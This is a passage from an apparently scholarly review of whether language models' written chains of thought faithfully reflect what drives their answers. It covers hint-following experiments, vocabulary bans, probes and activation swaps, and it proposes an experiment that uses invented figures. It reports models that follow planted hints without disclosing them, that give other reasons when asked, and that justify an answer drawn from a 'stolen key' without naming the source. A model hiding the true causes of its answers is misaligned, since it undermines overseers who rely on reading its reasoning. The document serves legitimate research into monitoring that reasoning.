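| Model | Item still listed, extreme | Disclosed, extreme | Item still listed, plausible | Disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the item in over 99% of runs, so the sentence changed the answers. This counts against the view that changing the words changes only the report. However, the sentence was a direct order, and an ordinary step of reasoning may affect the answer much less. When asked to explain the omission, the models mostly gave reasons other than the inserted sentence, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

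DeepSeek-R1's reported disclosure rates may be too low. The paper describes asking the follow-up question only in runs that left the item out, but its results count all 30,000 runs. If the rates cover every run, Hao and colleagues often asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had omitted something it had listed. Its disclosure rate for the plausible reason could then be as high as 63% among runs that did omit the item (35.3 / 0.564). The same calculation gives only 7% for the extreme reason.

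To count as a disclosure, a reply also had to present the inserted reason as the model's own, so a reply that correctly attributed the answer to an inserted sentence might not have counted. Even allowing for this, a model's later account of its answer can clearly omit a cause stated explicitly in its reasoning. Asking a model whether a vocabulary ban changed how it thought would be no more reliable.

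### What an omission proves

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation of a model's answer. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought nevertheless treated them as a way to interpret the model. To count as faithful, in their view, a text must be sound, have a causal effect on the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they expect a text to leave out much of the computation behind it, and they don't require it to match every internal operation. But a hint that changed the answer is clearly a relevant cause, so a faithful text would disclose it.

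Zaman and Srivastava consider a text that omits the hint incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In the pen example, the reasoning that never mentions the professor still contains "six groups of three", and the model may arrive at 12 dollars by reading those words. If so, the text leaves out why the model wrote "six" but includes the step that produced the answer.

In the three small models, at least 80% of switched answers came with reasoning that didn't disclose the hint. Replacing such reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, about 60% in one, and none of 83 in another. In swaps between hinted and unhinted prompts, the hint's effect through the text was usually larger than its direct effect when black squares marked the suggested option, and usually smaller when metadata gave the answer away. For the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written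 under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if a text omits the hint only because it is a compressed account, the model should sometimes include the hint when it tries again. They had models answer each question 128 times and kept the n answers that switched to the hinted option. If c of those texts disclose the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen texts does so is:

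faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 4 of 40 texts disclose the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88.

With the professor hint, the measure came close to 0.9 at k = 16 for the small model Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. With the black-squares and metadata hints, it hardly rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava interpret this difference between the hints as a sign that the professor hint mostly produces incomplete texts, while the other hints produce unfaithful ones.

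The contrast may only reflect different starting rates. In single attempts on school science questions, Gemma disclosed the professor hint in 17% of switched answers and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If every attempt independently had those chances, 16 attempts would yield at least one disclosure 95% of the time for the professor hint and 7% for the metadata hint, which roughly matches the observed pattern. A user also normally reads the text of only one attempt.

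The model that judged disclosure was unreliable too. When Zaman and Srivastava checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. Those figures would fit a judge that flagged 14 texts as disclosing the hint, was right about 5 of them, and missed 11 others. Their dots test doesn't depend on the judge, since it gave similar results on texts that contained no hint words. But faithful@k relies on the judge's verdicts, so repeated attempts increase false alarms along with real disclosures.

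The swaps are therefore the better argument, and they show that a text can omit a hint and still carry part of its effect. Barez and colleagues also say that a text can influence the answer without being faithful, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a text can omit and still count as faithful. On either view, the lack of any mention of a hint doesn't show that the text played no part in producing the answer.

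### A hint under a vocabulary ban

Banning certain words makes a model's failure to mention an influence even less informative. Suppose the ban covers "professor", "expert" and "Stanford". A model that obeys can't write "the professor picked 12", even if that is why it chose 12. The absence of those words therefore shows nothing about how the model chose its answer.

An experimenter could test whether the influence itself had changed by running each question four times, with and without the hint under both the ordinary instruction and the ban. The run with the ban but no hint is essential because the ban alone may change answers. If the model already answers 12 dollars under the ban without a hint, the professor's hint doesn't explain why it gives the same answer with one.

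The table shows what such an experiment might find, with invented figures.

| Instruction and outcome | Answers switched by the hint | Disclosed in the banned words | Disclosed in any words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Ban, same report in new words | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Ban, report lost | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| Ban, influence weakened | 15% | 0% | 60% |

A keyword search would give 0% for all three outcomes under the ban. The influence has weakened only in the last row, where the rate of disclosure in any words is unchanged. In the row above it, the model has nearly stopped disclosing the hint but follows it as often as before. Even an unchanged 40% wouldn't prove that the process was the same, since the hint might act through the text under one instruction and directly under the other. Swapping the texts would help determine whether this happened.

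Judging disclosure "in any words" is also difficult. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a model that took its answer from a supposedly stolen key and justified it "according to the given information". A keyword search would miss this phrase, and a judge might accept it as a disclosure even though it doesn't tell readers where the information came from.

The disclosure rate can fall even when the model's reporting habits haven't changed. Suppose a hint switches 400 of 1,000 answers, and the model discloses the hint in 240 of those 400 (60%). Under the ban, the hint no longer switches 200 of the 240 answers. That leaves 200 switched answers, 40 with a disclosure, so the rate drops to 20%, although the model reports the hint exactly as before wherever it still switches the answer. A fair comparison uses only questions on which the hint switches the answer under both instructions.

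Jehu-Appiah's bans wouldn't force a model to leave out a hint. Both E-Prime and the filler-word ban allow "the professor picked 12". If models disclosed hints less often under either ban, the missing vocabulary couldn't be the whole explanation. But both bans also shortened the answers, which left less room to mention a hint. A good control for a ban on the hint's own words would be a ban on equally common, unrelated words.

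The experimenter would also have to score the chain of thought and the final reply separately. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a brief reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Models follow rules about wording far better in their replies than in their chains of thought, so a ban could remove mentions of the professor from the reply but leave them in the chain of thought.

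No study that plants a hint under a vocabulary ban appears to have been published as of October 2026. The closest is by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a small Qwen model questions together with finished answers and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. In one condition, they told it not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more, according to this measure:

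Trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A large difference means seeing the answer determines much of what the model writes. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something think of it anyway.

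So an instruction can make the words and the dependence change in opposite directions. But this experiment differed from a hint test because the model had to justify the answer it received, whereas it can ignore a hint. The instruction was also to avoid revealing a conclusion, rather than to avoid particular words. Because the answer was fixed, the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have chosen differently.

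*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a forbidden concept remains detectable in a model's internal activity, but the evidence is correlational and leaves open whether the concept affects what the model writes. The set-up in *Don't Say It!* (2026) could be adapted to test this. Models play the word game Taboo, with words forbidden by instruction, by blocking them during generation, or by suppressing the related concepts inside the model. An experimenter could give the model a professor's opinion as a hint under each of these three conditions. If the hint still influenced the model under both bans on words, but not when the concept was suppressed, then the model didn't need the word "professor" to be influenced by the professor's opinion.

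## Measurements inside the model

If a model can follow a professor's opinion without writing "professor", the opinion must leave a trace somewhere other than the text the model writes. Researchers look for such traces in activations, the numbers a model computes at each token to choose the next one. Each token has its own long list of these numbers. In the first layer, the list contains little more than the token's identity. Each later layer updates the list, and the model turns the final version into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

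A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. For the pen question, a researcher could record the activations from thousands of other multiple-choice questions, along with the option the model eventually chose for each, and train a probe to predict the choice. If the probe gives 8 dollars a probability of 90% before the model has written any working, the activations already contain information about the answer.

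The information a probe finds may cause the model's answer, but it may also be a side effect of something else or go unused. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) applied probes to Gemma-2-9B as it worked through strings of nested brackets. A probe identified the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, yet the model got none of the questions right. However, each step of the working included the number of open brackets, so the probe may only have recovered a number already in the text.

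To find out what causes a model's answer, researchers have to change the activity inside the model. They delete a pattern of activity, add one, or copy one from another run, and then let the model continue. If this changes the answer and a random change of the same size does not, the pattern probably helps produce the answer.

### Answers that are readable before the text reaches them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning. The first was a probe that read the model's activations up to that point. The second, forced answering, was the same edit as Lanham and colleagues' early answering. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning text so far and either named the answer the model had settled on or reported that the model hadn't settled on one.

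On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while Gemini did so only later. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The table shows the differences between their rates of improvement. A figure near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model's internal state did.

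| Model and test | Probe against text | Forced answering against text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The report view fits DeepSeek-R1 fairly well on recall questions but poorly on hard science questions. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond was still about half as large as its gap on MMLU-Redux.

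On a recall question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe's reading rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. When the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, the text and the probe's reading changed at around the same time.

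Boppana and colleagues call reasoning of the first kind performative. The word implies a show for an audience, which the evidence doesn't establish. They note that training mainly rewards right answers, so it gives a model little incentive to state its answer early. Still, much of the text seems unnecessary for the answer. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

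They also looked at moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts.

Blocking the word "wait" mostly removes a report if the model's internal answer changes before the word appears, but it removes a cause if writing the word triggers the change. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's output on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shifts. These patterns changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues varied the threshold or the number of steps they searched, so it is still unclear which comes first.

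### Steps that the model writes but doesn't use

A readable answer doesn't show which sentences helped to produce it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps by slightly altering the numbers in them. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who tested reasoning in eleven languages.) They altered each step in two settings, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. In each setting, they measured how much the step affected the probability of the model's original answer:

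Effect of a step = P(answer | step intact) − P(answer | step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|effect, earlier steps intact| + |effect, earlier steps altered|)

In the pen problem, with invented figures, altering the step "each group costs 2 dollars" while the earlier steps are intact lowers the probability of the answer "8 dollars" from 0.90 to 0.86, an effect of 0.04. If the earlier steps have been altered, altering this step too lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20, an effect of 0.30. The step's score is the average of the two effects, (0.04 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.17. A test that altered only this step would have measured an effect of 0.04 and missed most of what the step can contribute.

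Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like genuine verification. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on reasoning shortened in this way. They claim a 66% reduction in length in the abstract, but the reported fall from 732 to 488 tokens is one third. Accuracy stayed at 88%.

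"Decorative" is probably too strong for some of these steps. The question stays intact in both settings, so a step could score low because the model can redo it in a single pass. Because the test alters numbers, it can't show whether the words around them matter.

Zhao and colleagues' next experiment bears more directly on the dispute over words, because it changed the model's use of a step without changing the text. They averaged the activations at high-scoring steps and subtracted the average at low-scoring ones to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction at a step should make the model use the step, and subtracting it should make the model ignore the step.

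To test the first effect, they took altered steps that the model had ignored and counted how often its right answer became wrong. To test the second, they took altered steps that had misled the model and counted how often its wrong answer became right. The table shows the results on MATH for a direction derived from AMC problems and for a random direction of the same size.

| Model | Made to use a step, direction | Made to use a step, random | Made to ignore a step, direction | Made to ignore a step, random |
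|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

Making a model use a step worked well in two of the three models. The evidence for making it ignore a step is weaker, since a random disturbance often worked nearly as well. Every figure also comes from whichever layer gave the best result. Still, the Qwen result is hard to reconcile with the identity view, because the words were the same and something else determined whether they affected the answer.

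A ban on words might also leave the reasoning steps unchanged but alter how much the model uses them. Comparing texts written with and without the ban could miss this.

### Whether later steps matter less

Ye and colleagues asked how the influence of a step depends on its position. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the margin between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best alternative:

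Loss of confidence = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50, which means the corrupted working made the model more confident in the right answer.

On school arithmetic, the average loss was 97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, the averages were 21, 84 and −52, respectively. All three models got at least 99% of the puzzles right, so here too, models with similar scores responded very differently to the written reasoning.

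They also claim that influence peaks 70 to 85% of the way through a chain and then decays. Their table doesn't support this very well. Only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak within that range, and in two the most influential step is the last one. Influence after the peak is also lower by definition, whatever the model is doing. Zhao and colleagues found that useful and useless steps were interleaved, and that later steps were on average more likely to matter. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, but there is no good case yet for a general rule about where in a chain reasoning stops mattering.

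### Words that the model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude models with a tool that lists the words a model is disposed to write, whether or not it goes on to write them. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations h at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

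J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result in the usual way gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because an activation might make the model write "eight" in one prompt but be unrelated to "eight" elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the kind of derivative it uses, and the patterns it finds the J-space. Around 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

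Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. Halfway through its layers, the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns without changing the rest of the activation, and the model then answered 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

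The model seems to work out the animal first and then the number of legs, because swapping the "spider" pattern took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" pattern already contained some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly. In another test, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers, all before the model wrote anything.

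Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing the same information elsewhere in the activations would affect the answer as much. They built a separate representation of each hidden step and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

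The patterns that carry silent reasoning are tied to words, so a defender of the identity view could cite this result as support. But the lens can only find patterns tied to single tokens, so its results will look like words, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that it misses any structure that relates one concept to another. More importantly, the model doesn't write these words. Forbidding "spider" in the output doesn't remove the "spider" pattern, so this version of the view gives little support to vocabulary bans.

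When a model writes out its reasoning, the text seems to do some of what the J-space otherwise does. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space's most active patterns, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell towards zero, while the model still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This fits the carrier view, since the model can apparently hold an intermediate result in either its text or its activations.

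Another experiment shows more clearly that information can be present in a model but unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about as visible through the lens in both tasks, and only the replacement showed that naming the author depended on it.

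### Thinking of one thing while writing another

A model's internal activity can differ between two runs that produce the same sentence. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruit. Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "orange" at the top across several layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Nothing about fruit or arithmetic appeared in the copied text.

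A larger set of trials compared an instruction to think about something, an instruction to ignore it, and no instruction. Without any instruction, the concept almost never reached the top of the list. Telling the model to ignore the concept produced more activity than not mentioning it, but much less than telling the model to think about it. Instructions such as "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore X", and merely mentioning the concept could activate it almost as much as asking the model to focus on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that "damn" and "failure" often became active when a forbidden concept appeared despite the instruction.

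This matters for vocabulary bans because most of them list the forbidden words. A prompt that forbids "certainly" may remove the word from the reply but make the idea of certainty more active inside the model. The effect may not extend to "is" or "very", because the trials used sums and categories of things, and words that mainly serve grammar may behave differently.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A rule that makes a model monitor its grammar could therefore bring information into the J-space that would otherwise stay out of it. E-Prime and the filler-word ban both require monitoring, so this effect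 wouldn't depend on the meaning of "to be".

### One concept behind two languages

Another swap crossed languages. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and it answered with the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger", along with "Chinese". When they replaced the English patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

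So the concept behind the answer was at least partly separate from the language of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English at those layers, and cite earlier work by Wendler and colleagues, who also decoded English-like intermediate steps from text in other languages. The pattern might instead represent size in no particular language, with the lens listing "big" because it is the nearest single token. Either reading weakens the assumption that the model works throughout in the language it writes.

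The experiment tested only a one-word answer, though, so it doesn't show that long reasoning follows the same course in Chinese and English. The differences that Sun and colleagues found between written steps, and that Li and colleagues found between moral verdicts, could still be real. A model with a shared concept of "family" could still bring it up more often in one language than in another.

### Reasoning in loops instead of words

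The hidden steps in these experiments all fit within one pass through the layers. Some researchers have built models that can reason for longer without writing. An early example, Coconut, feeds the last layer's internal state back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would have to choose a word.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a more recent family of looped models called Ouro, which can send each token through the same layers four times before producing the next one. A small added component estimates after each pass whether to stop, so a harder token can get more computation without any extra text. If it gives a 20% chance of stopping after the first pass and a 50% chance after the second, the total chance of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the model stops after two passes.

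Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. In controlled experiments, looping made a model much better at combining facts but didn't increase its capacity to store them, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter. One would expect this sort of gain if the extra passes do some reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that these internal passes agree with the final answer better than written reasoning does, and take this as a sign of greater faithfulness. This is weak evidence, because the passes would agree perfectly with the final answer if the model fixed that answer on the first pass and never revised it.

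Ouro shows that a language model can take further steps of reasoning without turning each one into a word. It doesn't directly refute Jehu-Appiah's claim that nothing lies beneath the words, because that claim concerns standard language models. But standard models also reason this way, over fewer steps, in the spider question and the calculation with 21 and 42. Both examples count against the claim, though the depth limit that Korbak and colleagues describe still applies to these models.

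### A test of word bans inside the model

Jehu-Appiah recorded only what the models wrote, and outsiders can't inspect the activations of any of the six models. Anthropic can, and Haiku 4.5 is both one of the six and one of the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. Other researchers could use an open model, since Anthropic has released code for the lens. The experiment would need four stages:

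1. Run the same questions many times under no ban, E-Prime and the filler-word ban, with a fixed format for the final answer so that the scoring program can't misread it. Use half of the runs to find questions where a ban reliably changes the answer, and the other half for the measurements, so that lucky runs don't count twice.
2. Force an answer under each instruction before the model writes any working.
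3. Let the model reason, and find the internal features that drive its answer. A probe or the lens can suggest candidates, but a feature counts only if suppressing it changes the answer.
4. Copy those features from one condition into another and see whether the answer follows.

The last stage could use a variant of the swap formula:

h(new) = h + V × (c′ − c)

Here h is the activation in the ordinary run, V holds the directions of the chosen features, c is their strength in the ordinary run, and c′ is their strength in the run with the ban. The rest of the activation does not change.

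Suppose a model must decide whether to give a transfusion to a patient who refuses it. The model treats him when it reasons in ordinary English, but respects his refusal when it reasons in E-Prime, which is English without "to be". A feature for consent is strong in the E-Prime run, and suppressing it reverses the choice. The experimenter then raises that feature to the same strength in the ordinary run. If the model now respects the refusal, E-Prime probably worked by making consent count for more. If banning filler words also strengthens the feature, removing "to be" wasn't necessary to strengthen it.

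The two runs contain different words, so their tokens don't line up. The experimenter can copy features only when the model is about to answer, but by then the features may reflect a finished decision. Another option is to place the same written working under both instructions, as in the text swaps, so that every token of the working has a counterpart. The experimenter can then copy features from the end of the prompt or from particular steps while the text stays fixed.

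In their pure forms, the three views predict:

| Measurement | Identity view | Carrier view | Report view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer before any working | Same with and without the ban | Same with and without the ban | Already different |
| Features that drive the answer when the steps match but the words don't | Different | Same | Set by the prompt, whatever the words |
| Features copied from steps reworded to obey the ban | Answer changes | No change | No change |
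| Features copied from the end of the ban's prompt, old working kept | No change | No change | Answer changes |

The first row is easy to measure and could resolve much of the question. If the forced answer has already changed before the model starts writing out its reasoning, a word missing from that written reasoning can't have caused the change.

Comparing the two bans would test the explanations for the gain. The cognitive restructuring hypothesis predicts that E-Prime brings out features that the filler-word ban doesn't, and that copying them raises accuracy. The regularizer account predicts that the two bans have much the same internal effect, so copying features from either should raise accuracy by about the same amount.

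A transplant can fail for reasons unrelated to the ban, so the experiment needs controls. Copying features between two ordinary runs would show how much answers change without a ban, and using random directions of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes them. The experimenter should also repeat the spider swap under all three instructions. The swap failed 30 to 46% of the time even on simple questions. If it stopped working under E-Prime, we could learn nothing about the ban from a failed transplant on an ethical dilemma.
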